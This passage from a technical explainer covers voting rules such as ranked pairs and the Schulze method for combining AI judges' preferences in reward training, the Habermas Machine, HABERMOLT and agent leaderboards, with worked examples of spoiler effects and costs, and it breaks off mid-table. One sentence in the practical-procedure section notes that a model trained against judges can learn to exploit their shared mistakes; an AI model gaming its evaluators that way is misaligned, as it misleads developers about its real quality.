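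The Schulze method has an advantage when margins are equal. In another of Schulze's examples, restated here with 23 judges and responses w, x, y and z, the majority preferences, with margins in parentheses, are y over z (9), w over y (7), z over w (7), x over z (5), x over y (3) and w over x (1). If ranked pairs takes w over y before z over w, the ranking is w, x, y, z. In the other order, the ranking is x, y, z, w, so tie-breaking alone moves w from first place to last. The Schulze method always puts x first and y above z, and only w's place among the lower three is undecided. For a small panel with many equal margins, ranked pairs could therefore give the same response the highest or the lowest reward depending on how ties are arbitrarily broken.

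### How far a reordering can spread

The Schulze method guarantees that removing a response outside the Smith set does not reorder the responses inside it, and that removing a response inside the set does not reorder those outside it.

An earlier section proved the first part. The second holds because no response outside the Smith set beats one inside it, so a path between two responses outside the set never enters it, and the path's strength depends only on responses outside the set. The same reasoning applies to the chains that ranked pairs accepts, so both methods give both guarantees.

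We can divide the responses into tiers by finding the Smith set, setting it aside, finding the Smith set of the remaining responses, and continuing until none are left. Every response in a tier beats every response in the tiers below it. Removing a response can reorder only the other responses in its tier. If no pair is tied, each tier is either a single response or a group of at least three that contains a cycle.

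In the field with d, the tiers are d alone, then a, b and c together. If eight responses contain just one cycle of three, removing the middle response of the three is the only one of the eight possible removals that changes the order of the others.

Some training methods use only the top and bottom of the ranking. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs in which one response is marked as better, and *Voting with the Graph* includes a version that pairs the best of 16 responses with the worst. If one response beats all the others and another loses to all the others, ranked pairs and the Schulze method rank them first and last. Removing any of the other 14 responses then leaves the pair unchanged, even if there are cycles among those 14.

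### Rewards can change when the order does not

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that samples a group of responses to a prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

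Suppose a response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. For the ranking d, c, b, a, the rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −3, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The table gives the results after GRPO's adjustment, for the full group and after three different removals:

| Response | Full group | Without a | Without a and b | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
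| d | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.22 |
| b | −0.45 | −1.22 | | |
| a | −1.34 | | | 0.00 |

Removing a, or both a and b, leaves the remaining responses in the same order. But training encourages c when all the responses are present, c has no effect once a is removed, and training discourages c once both a and b are removed. A guarantee about order therefore does little to constrain the size or even the sign of a reward.

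Fixed scores have the same problem, although averaging them rules out spoilers. If three responses score 6, 5 and 1, the second is 1 point above their average, but half a point below the average if the third is removed.

This dependence is deliberate, because the group's average estimates how well the model usually answers the prompt. With fixed scores, a response gets a higher reward in a weak group than in a strong one. Over many random groups, subtracting the average leaves a reward proportional to the response's score minus the model's usual score, so the group's effect is mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this by weighting groups differently.

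Removing b alone is different because it also changes which of c and a training favors, from c to a. An operator who wants to measure the harm spoilers do in training should therefore count these reversals separately from ordinary shifts in reward.

### Teaching a reward model the majority order

A developer may also use several judges' comparisons to train one reward model, which then scores new responses. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) asked whether the usual training methods meet two requirements. Unanimity requires the model to score x higher than y if every judge prefers x. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking and some model of the chosen type can produce it, training yields that ranking. A method that meets the second requirement has no spoilers as long as there is no cycle and the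 model can represent the majority order.

They studied linear reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Training picks the weights that minimize a total loss. Each time a judge prefers x to y, that comparison adds ℓ(r(y) − r(x)) to the total, where r is the score. In Bradley-Terry training, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), so the added loss is large when the model scores y far above x.

Ge and colleagues prove that this approach can violate both requirements, even when the judges compare every pair equally often and a linear model could reproduce each judge's ranking. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry training and most other common convex losses.

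The two failures have different causes. Bradley-Terry training can depart from the majority order even when every response can have any score, because it then ranks responses as the Borda count does. The Borda count always respects unanimity, so violations of unanimity come from restricting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single set of weights must fit all the comparisons at once. If a unanimous preference depends on features that matter little to the overall fit, training may violate it to fit other comparisons better. They also cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the result beyond linear models. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so the theorem identifies a possible failure but doesn't establish how often it happens.

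*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on majority labels restores the majority order when each response can have its own score. This training produces the Copeland order because of the link with the Borda count. When each label records only which response won the majority vote, a response's Borda score is its share of head-to-head victories.

If there is a Condorcet winner, no finite score for the winner fits these labels best, because raising it always improves the fit. A small penalty on large scores fixes this and keeps the Copeland order, if every pair appears equally often.

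Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why standard training works well despite its theoretical failures. Most datasets have only one label per comparison, so each pair has a clear winner, and training gives the top score to any response that wins all its comparisons. But that response may not be the Condorcet winner among the people or judges the data represents, because if 60% of people prefer x to y, a single label still favors y 40% of the time.

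Majority labels do not solve the problem for linear models. According to Ge and colleagues, training on majorities can restore the majority order, but any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity. Such a method treats a 9-to-0 preference like a 5-to-4 one, so when it has to override a preference, it may override a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues propose a method that first restricts the model to rankings that respect every unanimous preference and then, from the top place down, favors responses with the most victories. This method meets both the majority-order and unanimity requirements.

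Copeland is also vulnerable to spoilers when there is a cycle. In the 21-judge example, r and s have two victories each, and p and q have one each. Without q, the other three have one victory each, so r and s lose their lead over p.

### Removing cycles before computing rewards

*Voting with the Graph*, first posted in October 2025, measures the share of prompts on which a single judge's strict preferences contain at least one cycle, called the Cycle Incidence Rate. With four responses per prompt, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts.

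A judge with a low rate is not necessarily accurate. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B with four different instructions. The instruction that produced the lowest rate, 2.3%, also produced the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, while the one that produced the highest rate, 6.7%, produced the highest accuracy, 85.7%. Instructions that encouraged the judge to declare ties left fewer strict preferences that could form a cycle.

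The paper's training method removes cycles in three steps:

1. Arrange the responses in an order. Unbeaten responses go to the front and those without a victory go to the back. When neither kind is left, the response with the most victories minus defeats comes next.
2. Discard every preference that contradicts this order.
3. Reward each response with its victories minus its defeats among the remaining preferences, and adjust the rewards as GRPO does.

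The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model scored 52.9 with the new method, 51.6 with rewards based on plain win rates, and 49.1 before training. Each figure is an average of five runs that typically varied by about one point, so the 1.3-point gain over win-rate rewards is about twice its standard error. With a smaller model and a related training method, the gain was 0.6 points.

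It seems to matter which preference the method removes, because resolving conflicts at random scored 51.6, the same as leaving the cycles in. HodgeRank, which fits scores to the comparisons by least squares, scored 52.5, too close to 52.9 to tell which method is better. The researchers did not test ranked pairs or the Schulze method.

In an isolated cycle of three, every response has one win and one loss, so the method has to make an arbitrary choice. Plain win rates would give all three the same reward. A panel of judges also provides margins, which ranked pairs and the Schulze method can use to override the weakest majority.

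The method's assumption that cycles are mostly mistakes also matters when the whole ranking is used for training. In simulations where a judge made independent errors about a true ranking, 85.2% of the preferences the method discarded were errors, compared with 20.1% of preferences picked at random.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, takes the more cautious approach of merging the responses in a cycle into one tier and treating them as about equally good. If no pair is tied in the majority vote, adding or removing a response can create or break a tie between two others in the ranking, but it can never reverse their order. For x to rank strictly above y, there must be no chain of majority preferences from y to x, and removing another response cannot create one. But the model learns nothing about the order within a tier, so in the nine-judge example, the 7-to-2 preference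 for c over b would have no effect on training.

### Training without a ranking

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model without turning preferences into a ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game in which two language models answer the same prompts, and the one whose response people or judges prefer wins. The goal of training is a model whose responses win at least half the time on average against any rival. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, that model draws its response from a maximal lottery.

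In practice, training compares the model's responses with those from versions of itself, and a penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from. Each comparison needs only a preference between two responses, so a cycle causes no contradiction. The training target also doesn't depend on which few responses the system sampled for one ranking.

Spoilers are still possible, as they are under any maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues add that although exact clones cannot change the lottery, approximate clones can, however close to exact they are.

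There is also a welfare argument for this approach. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about people who follow the Bradley-Terry model but value responses differently. The theorem concerns the ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. As people's choices become more sensitive to differences in value, the worst-case ratio for standard reward training without a penalty is at least about twice that for a maximal lottery. If each person supplies only one comparison, no other method can have a much better worst case than the lottery. The result concerns average satisfaction, so it does not show that the lottery is better at finding a correct answer when one exists.

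## Where have these methods been used with AI evaluators?

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements meant to capture what a group of people agree on and uses the Schulze method to choose among them. A public platform has since applied the same method to rankings made by AI agents, and researchers have used ranked pairs to compare AI models. The published tests mostly measure how good the winner is or whether different rules agree, and they provide little evidence on whether a losing candidate can change the result.

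### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups, usually of five people, discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. A language model then wrote many candidate statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how much each person would like each statement. The system turned these scores into a predicted ranking for each person and combined the rankings in a simulated election.

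The people then ranked a few of the resulting statements themselves, and a second election determined the winner. They wrote criticisms of the winning statement, the machine produced revised statements, and they ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election resembles a panel of AI judges. The same reward model makes the predictions for all five voters, given a different person's opinion each time, so its errors may be similar across voters.

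According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each simulated election has 16 candidate statements, and only the Schulze winner is kept. The machine runs four of these elections, and the people rank the four winners. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, instead describe the four statements as the top four from one simulated election. The first account fits the original article better, because each simulated election there returns only its top statement.

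If all four statements came from one election, the result would depend on second, third and fourth place as well as first. A losing statement could then be a spoiler, so that removing it changed which statements people saw, even if one statement beat all the others. With separate elections, only first place matters.

Separate elections also preserve an overall Condorcet winner. If 64 statements are split into four elections of 16, a statement that beats each of the other 63 in the predicted rankings wins its election and reaches the final four, however the statements are grouped. If people's real rankings agree with the predictions, it also wins the final vote. Without an overall Condorcet winner, the result may depend on the grouping.

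### Why DeepMind chose the Schulze method

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that is independent of clones, so that very similar statements would not split the vote. *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing the research, adds that every election used the Schulze method and that the researchers also valued its resistance to strategic voting. This resistance matters only when people vote, since the reward model's predictions are not strategic.

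Independence of clones is a sensible requirement here, because a language model that summarizes the same five opinions 16 times will probably repeat itself. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), a later article about the system, it prevented only exact duplicates. Near copies could therefore compete, and the guarantee holds in full only if all five predicted rankings place them together, with no other summary in between.

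Independence of clones does not keep similar statements from being selected together, although Revel and Pénigaud write that it does. Under the Schulze method, all the clones in a group have equally strong paths to and from any statement outside the group, so no outside statement can rank between them. If the best statement had three clones, the top four places would all go to the same idea. The rule prevents copies from hurting each other's chances, but a system meant to offer people a varied choice needs another way to provide it.

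The reward model produces scores, so the system could have ruled out spoilers by averaging them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that averaging assumes we can compare the strength of different people's preferences. People could also gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement. The Schulze method avoids both problems.

Ties deserve more attention in a system of this size because the tie-breaking rule can decide which statement wins. Sixteen statements form 120 pairs. With five voters and no tied scores, each pair's margin must be 1, 3 or 5, so at least 40 pairs share the same margin.

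### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with statements by a group member who was trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters also found its statements clearer and more informative.

In three larger experiments, 1,692 participants in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds of discussion. People preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also became less divided, with the larger side's lead over the smaller growing by about eight percentage points on average. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in a separate experiment where people read one another's opinions without the machine's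 statements.

These results support the system as a whole. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements. That is good evidence for generating many candidates and selecting one using predicted rankings, but none of these results show that the Schulze method selects better statements than ranked pairs or the Borda count would.

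### Did anyone test the machine for spoilers?

No experiment in the main article recounts the votes after adding or removing a losing statement. In the simulated elections, however, the reward model scores each statement separately, according to the LessWrong summary, so adding one can't change the scores of the others. The guarantee for statements outside the Smith set therefore applies, as long as the tie-breaking order stays fixed.

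The condition is less certain to hold when people vote, because they rank four statements together, and seeing a fourth may change how they compare the other three.

DeepMind has published the data, so anyone could easily delete statements from the saved rankings and recompute the winner. The closest existing figure is from Delemazure, who found that removing a loser changed the ranked pairs result in 5% of his groups of five.

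*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) varied the number of candidates in a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. It scored each winning statement by how poorly it fitted the participant it suited least, so lower scores are better. The average score was 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with 20, and 15.55 with 50, so adding candidates brought no clear improvement. But the average can stay the same even if the winner changes often, so we can't tell from these averages how many of the additional statements were spoilers.

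### Agents that vote for their users

The Habermas Machine still asks people to rank the final statements, but on HABERMOLT, a public website, AI agents do this for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that interview their users, keep notes on their views, and then join discussions without them. The agents write candidate statements and rank all of them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The site had 159 agents and 140 discussions at the time of the report.

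HABERMOLT is unusually exposed to spoilers because agents can add statements at any time. The rankings that other agents have already submitted don't include the new statement, so the site inserts it in the middle of each one and recomputes the winner. Agents can move it up or down later. Low and colleagues call the middle an unbiased starting position.

A statement placed this way can still be a spoiler. Suppose nine agents have ranked four statements:

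| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | w | c |
| 2 | b | c | w | a |
| 2 | a | c | w | b |
| 3 | w | a | b | c |

Statement w beats each of the others by 5 to 4, so it is the Condorcet winner. One agent now adds a statement x, which it also ranks in the middle, and the site puts x between second and third place in the other eight rankings. Statement x beats w by 6 to 3 but loses to statement a by 7 to 2. The path from a through x to w has strength 3, while all of w's victories have a margin of 1. Statement a therefore wins under both the Schulze method and ranked pairs. Adding x changed the winner, even though x lost and eight of the nine agents haven't evaluated it.

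The new statement has this effect because it splits every ranking into a top half and a bottom half. Statement a is in the top half for seven agents, and w for only three. There may be a good case for electing a, but the agents' rankings of the original four statements haven't changed, and by those rankings w beats a.

Such a placement is harmless if the current winner beats every other statement and is in the top half of most rankings, because the winner then beats the newcomer too and remains the Condorcet winner. An operator can check for this and, if it doesn't hold, would be safer leaving the newcomer out of the count until the agents have ranked it. Low and colleagues found that users and agents rarely revised earlier contributions, so some automatic placements may last a long time.

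They compared the Schulze method with the Bradley-Terry model on the same rankings from ten discussions. Two language models judged whether each user would prefer the winning statement to one written by a single model that had read all the opinions. The table gives the share of clear verdicts in favor of each method's statement, and a score from 1 to 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on it:

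| Rule | Preferred, GPT-5.4 mini | Preferred, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Practical, GPT-5.4 mini | Practical, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Bradley-Terry | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The two judges disagree by 31 percentage points about the same Schulze winners, while the two rules differ by only five points under either judge. With only ten discussions, a five-point difference is too small to favor one rule. Low and colleagues did not report how often adding or removing a statement changed the winner.

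Their data also suggest that the agents are less independent than the users they represent. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. If the agents' rankings are also this similar, they will produce fewer cycles than the users' own rankings would, but the lack of cycles would partly reflect the habits of language models.

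### Ranking AI agents by voting

Voting rules can also rank AI systems across many tasks, with each task as a voter. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues named this approach Voting-as-Evaluation. Besides maximal lotteries, they tested ranked pairs, the Schulze method and several other rules on game-playing agents, language models and human competitions. They included ranked pairs and the Schulze method because both are independent of clones.

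They mainly criticized Elo, a rating system from chess that uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. In one of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Fitted to these three agents, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, although A and C haven't changed. The agents' ranking stays the same here, but copies can reverse it in other cases.

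Lanctot and colleagues say that voting can be more robust to changes in the set of agents than Nash averaging, which rates agents using a game between agents and tasks. This is the closest that work on AI agents comes to a claim about spoilers. However, it compares voting only with Nash averaging, so it doesn't show how often ranked pairs or the Schulze method would change the winner.

Voting rules usually assume that every voter ranks every candidate, which is often untrue of AI evaluations. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, designed a method for incomplete data. It gives each agent a rating θ. Whenever a voter prefers a to b, the method adds a penalty of

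1 / (1 + exp((θ(a) − θ(b)) / τ)),

where τ is a small positive number. The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's, and close to 1 if it is well below. The total is therefore roughly the number of times that the ratings disagree with a voter, which is what Kemeny's rule minimizes. The Bradley-Terry penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as the error gets larger, so a few badly predicted comparisons can outweigh many narrow ones.

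The researchers prove that the ratings with the lowest total penalty put a Condorcet winner first when there is one. In that case, removing losing agents can't change the winner, provided the computer finds the lowest total. Without a Condorcet winner, the method shares the weaknesses of Kemeny's rule, including its sensitivity to clones.

On 865 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive, the method's ranking differed from the best possible one on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the test. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so 4.3% is about one pair. In a simulated tournament with noisy results, the method recovered the true ranking more accurately than the alternatives did when at least 59% of the data was missing.

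The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players. The average player appeared in about four games, and fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of players met. On held-out games, the new method came closer to the best possible ranking than Elo or the earlier voting methods. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are poorly suited to such data because they need margins that almost no pair has. A panel that compares all eight responses to a prompt doesn't have this problem. These tests vary the amount of data, which is different from removing a candidate.

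### Four models and no cycles

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ranked pairs with the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry model. Four language models classified 253 answers that Japanese companies had given to investors, on a scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The study used five versions of the instructions, three temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is) and five ways of scoring the results. Each of the 75 combinations acted as a voter that ranked the four models.

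Two of the scoring methods did not distinguish the models well. One gave credit for near misses, so a program that always chose the most common label would have scored 91%. The other used each model's accuracy on its worst category, and the rarest category had only two examples. Chang and colleagues excluded both methods, using criteria they had chosen before ranking the models.

On the remaining 45 combinations, all three rules ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Claude was the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others in 67% to 82% of the combinations, and there were no cycles. The majorities therefore prove that removing any one model would not change how ranked pairs orders the other three, though the study didn't test this.

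On all 75 combinations, the Bradley-Terry model reversed the bottom two places, while the Borda count and ranked pairs did not. The Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count must give the same order when every voter compares every pair and both rules treat ties alike, so they probably treated ties differently here. Accuracy on a category with two examples can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so at least two of the four models always tied on that measure.

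Finding no cycles among four models is weak evidence that larger sets would have none. Four models form only four triples, while eight responses form 56 and 20 form 1,140. Even if all 45 combinations had ranked the models at random, each triple would have had less than a 9% chance of forming a cycle, so there would have been no cycle at least 64% of the time.

The 45 voters were also not very independent, because they came from 15 sets of answers per model, each scored in three ways, and all used the same 253 questions. Claude was also the clear leader. With the standard instructions, it classified 61.7% of the answers correctly, while the other models scored between 54.2% and 56.1%. Best-of-n responses from a single model may not have a clear leader.

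Chang and colleagues also removed one scoring method at a time and checked whether the three rules still agreed. The scoring methods act as the voters, so this did not test for spoilers, which would require removing models.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

When rules disagree, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues propose in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* to choose the one whose results would change least if the data were collected again. To estimate this, an operator can split the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both groups, and measure how much its two rankings differ. The operator then chooses the rule with the smallest average difference.

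This is attractive for leaderboards, where thousands of prompts can act as voters and a developer wants a ranking that another sample of prompts would reproduce. It is harder to use for a single best-of-n decision, because splitting a panel of, say, five judges leaves groups of only two and three. An operator could instead average the differences over many prompts.

But a rule can be very consistent in this sense and still have spoilers. In the earlier five-judge example, the Borda count elects b only because c is present, while ranked pairs elects a with or without c. Suppose 1,000 judges divide in the same proportions, with 600 ranking the responses a, b, c and 400 ranking them b, c, a. If we split these judges into two random groups of 500, each rule will almost always give the same ranking in both groups, so both rules will score about the same on the test. To compare the rules' resistance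 to spoilers, an operator has to keep the judges fixed and change the set of responses.

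## How could an evaluation system keep these guarantees in practice?

The guarantees hold as long as the margin between two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are being ranked. A system can do this by having each judge compare every pair separately, saving the verdicts, and applying ranked pairs or the Schulze method to them. Responses outside the Smith set then can't affect the winner. But the winner may still depend on noisy verdicts or on mistakes that the judges share, and a model trained against the judges can learn to exploit those shared mistakes.

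### A procedure for one prompt

1. Fix the judges' versions, instructions and settings, along with a tie-breaking rule.
2. Generate the responses and drop exact duplicates.
3. Have each judge compare every pair twice, once in each order. Each comparison should show only the prompt and the two responses.
4. Save the verdicts and compute the margin for each pair.
5. If one response beats all the others, return it.
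6. Otherwise, find the Smith set and apply ranked pairs or the Schulze method.
7. Remove losing members of the Smith set, singly and in groups, and record which removals change the winner.

If a judge picks a different response when the order is reversed, the simplest option is to record a tie. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models judging the relevance of texts changed their choice on about 24% to 45% of pairs when the order was reversed. In around three-quarters of those cases, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, so a system can't rely on confidence to identify unstable verdicts.

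With so many ties, an odd number of judges no longer guarantees a majority. If five judges each tie 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random, the whole panel ties on about 20% of pairs. Qian and colleagues instead average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If a judge gives x a 90% chance of being better when x comes first and a 30% chance when x comes second, the average is 60%, so x gets the vote. This produces fewer ties but counts a weak preference as a full vote.

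A reward model makes a convenient tie-breaker because its scores give a complete ranking. If it scores each response separately, the order of any two responses doesn't depend on which others are being compared.

The removal tests in step 7 need no new comparisons. A Smith set of five has four losing members, which form 15 possible groups to remove. Even if all 16 responses are in the set, there are only 32,767 groups, and a computer can try them all.

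*Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) describes another figure that is useful to record, the smallest number of comparisons that would have to be reversed for the winner to lose. It shows how much the result depends on individual verdicts, whereas the removal tests show how much it depends on the set of candidates.

### What it costs

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so five judges make 1,200 comparisons if they see each pair in both orders. Five reward models give only 80 scores, one per response from each model. Comparing n responses this way takes n − 1 times as many calls as scoring them.

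Language models can also score responses one at a time, but their scores often tie. In Landesberg's experiment, the highest-scoring response tied with at least one other 99% of the time.

A sorting algorithm would need fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but it assumes that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that judges break this assumption, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

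An operator who needs only the winner can safely compare fewer pairs. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 contests. Every response except the champion has failed to beat some opponent, so only the champion can be the Condorcet winner. The champion has already faced four opponents, and comparing it with the other 11 shows whether it is the Condorcet winner. The whole procedure takes 26 pairs, or 260 comparisons.

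If the champion is not the Condorcet winner, the panel compares the remaining pairs, and the total is still 1,200 comparisons. If one prompt in ten has no Condorcet winner, the average is at most 354 per prompt.

A Condorcet winner that beats all 15 other responses wins regardless of how those responses would compare with each other. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) studies the smallest sets of comparisons that guarantee a win under several other rules.

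### Ranked pairs or the Schulze method?

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method can elect different responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, they elect the same response if no pair is tied and the Smith set has three members whose pairwise margins all differ.

Ranked pairs is better than the Schulze method for training and for any system that discards weak responses in stages, because removing the lowest-ranked response leaves the others in the same order. It is also better at choosing between clones, as long as one judge's ranking breaks the ties.

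For a small panel that has to pick one response, the Schulze method is better than ranked pairs because it doesn't have to order equal margins and can quickly find all the tied winners. The operator can then see when the tie-breaking rule decided the result.

There is little evidence that either rule is more accurate than plain win rates. Gupta and Kumar ranked eight summarization systems with the Schulze method and with win rates, then compared the results with human rankings. For two of the four judges, both methods agreed with people equally well. The Schulze method matched the human order on one more pair of systems for the third judge and one fewer for the fourth.

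Some voting theorists prefer ranked pairs because it makes working out how to manipulate an election computationally hard in more cases than the Schulze method does. But *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that this protection is weak under both rules when there are few candidates. Computational hardness is therefore not a good reason to choose between them for 16 candidates.

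### When the Smith set has several members

An operator can accept the rule's choice, add judges, or ask a person to decide. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that any response in the Smith set would be adequate, since no single text is likely to beat every other possible text. That standard is too permissive, because in the earlier 13-judge example all four responses are in the Smith set even though every judge ranks a below b.

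Ranked pairs and the Schulze method never elect a response that every judge ranks below the same alternative. Accepting their choice is therefore safer than picking an arbitrary member of the set, and it is reasonable when a slightly worse response would do little harm.

Adding judges can help when the smallest margin in the cycle is narrow. In the nine-judge example, a beats c by one vote, so two more judges who preferred c to a would make c the Condorcet winner. Those judges would need only 12 comparisons to judge each pair of the three responses in both orders. Responses outside the Smith set still couldn't affect the result, because the new judges would see the same three responses whether or not the others were included.

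The operator should decide in advance how many judges to add, so that they can't keep adding judges until a favored response wins. More judges of the same kind may also contribute little. Kohli found that going from five judges to nine raised the effective number of independent judges only from 1.96 to 2.18.

A person is better placed to resolve a cycle when the stakes are high or the judges disagree about which qualities matter. Gupta and Kumar recommend human follow-up for documents with cycles, after finding that removing the cycles automatically did not consistently bring rankings closer to human ones. The person needs to read only the responses in the Smith set.

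A leaderboard can also leave out prompts that produce cycles. Huang and colleagues reword each prompt several times and discard the versions that produce too many. This can make the ranking more consistent, but it may also remove the prompts on which the best models are hardest to separate.

### Judges that see more than two responses

As an earlier section noted, a judge that sees the whole field at once may compare two responses differently when a third is present.

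Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this effect in Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list. They recorded the odds of the right answer against its strongest rival, then added a third option. Their tasks involved classifying short texts, such as bank customers' questions, so the results may not carry over to judges of long responses.

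Every kind of added option moved the odds by more than the random variation between runs. An unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted the odds enough to turn a 50% chance into about 55%. A paraphrase of the wrong answer had the largest effect, enough to turn 50% into 61% to 63%. On the banking questions, Jev's first choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases after the researchers added an unrelated, random or similar option, and in 15% after they added a paraphrase. These figures may include noise and cases where the new option came first.

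Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing responses two at a time is a compromise, because it gives the judge another response to compare against without showing it a third.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models choose less well as the number of options grows, and that they tend to favor options listed early. Splitting the list into groups and trying several orders helped, but takes more computation.

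A reward model can have the same weakness. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents one that reads a group of responses and ranks them together. Before relying on a reward model's scores, an operator should check that a response gets the same score regardless of which other responses are included.

Information about other responses can also reach a judge indirectly, for example if the operator runs several comparisons in one conversation or writes the judging instructions after reading the responses. Unrelated questions in the same call did not affect Jev's answers, but an operator would need to check that this holds for each judge.

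### Missing comparisons

Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare pairs of responses. All ten gave usable verdicts on 1,133 of 1,195 pairs in one dataset, but on only 635 of 800 in another. At the first dataset's rate, about six of the 120 pairs among 16 responses would lack at least one usable verdict.

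Requiring a fixed output format can prevent some of these failures. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, adopted one after a program failed to read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts in an early test.

Treating a missing verdict as unknown is better than recording it as a tie. If k verdicts are missing for a pair, the final margin can differ from the current one by at most k. A response is therefore certain to be the Condorcet winner if its lead over each rival exceeds the number of missing verdicts for that pair. If no response meets this test, the operator can start by repeating the missing comparisons that involve the leading responses.

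Working out which responses could still win is harder in other cases. When the gaps are in the table of pairwise results, *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*, by Aziz, Brill and colleagues, gives fast methods for most of the rules it studies. When the gaps are in individual judges' rankings, *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) proves that the problem is computationally hard for ranked pairs, even if each ranking leaves at most eight pairs undecided.

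Some benchmarks leave out comparisons to save money. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge. Anchor-based results contain no direct comparisons between the other models, so ranked pairs and the Schulze method can't do much with them.

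Spreading a limited number of comparisons across all the candidates is more promising. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), six models each evaluated three of the others instead of all five, and the rankings stayed largely the same. But a missing comparison might be one the leader would have lost, so a similar ranking doesn't mean the guarantees hold.

### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A judge can give different verdicts on the same pair even when its version and instructions stay fixed. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's output least random. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a reversal rate of about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Across the four judges, the overall rate ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%.

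In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found a higher average of 13.6% for two older OpenAI models, using closely matched responses and a higher temperature.

Suppose each of five judges independently reverses its verdict with the same probability. The chance that a rerun reverses the panel's majority depends heavily on the original margin:

| Original vote | Each judge reverses 5% of the time | Each judge reverses 13.6% of the time |
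|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 13% | 28% |
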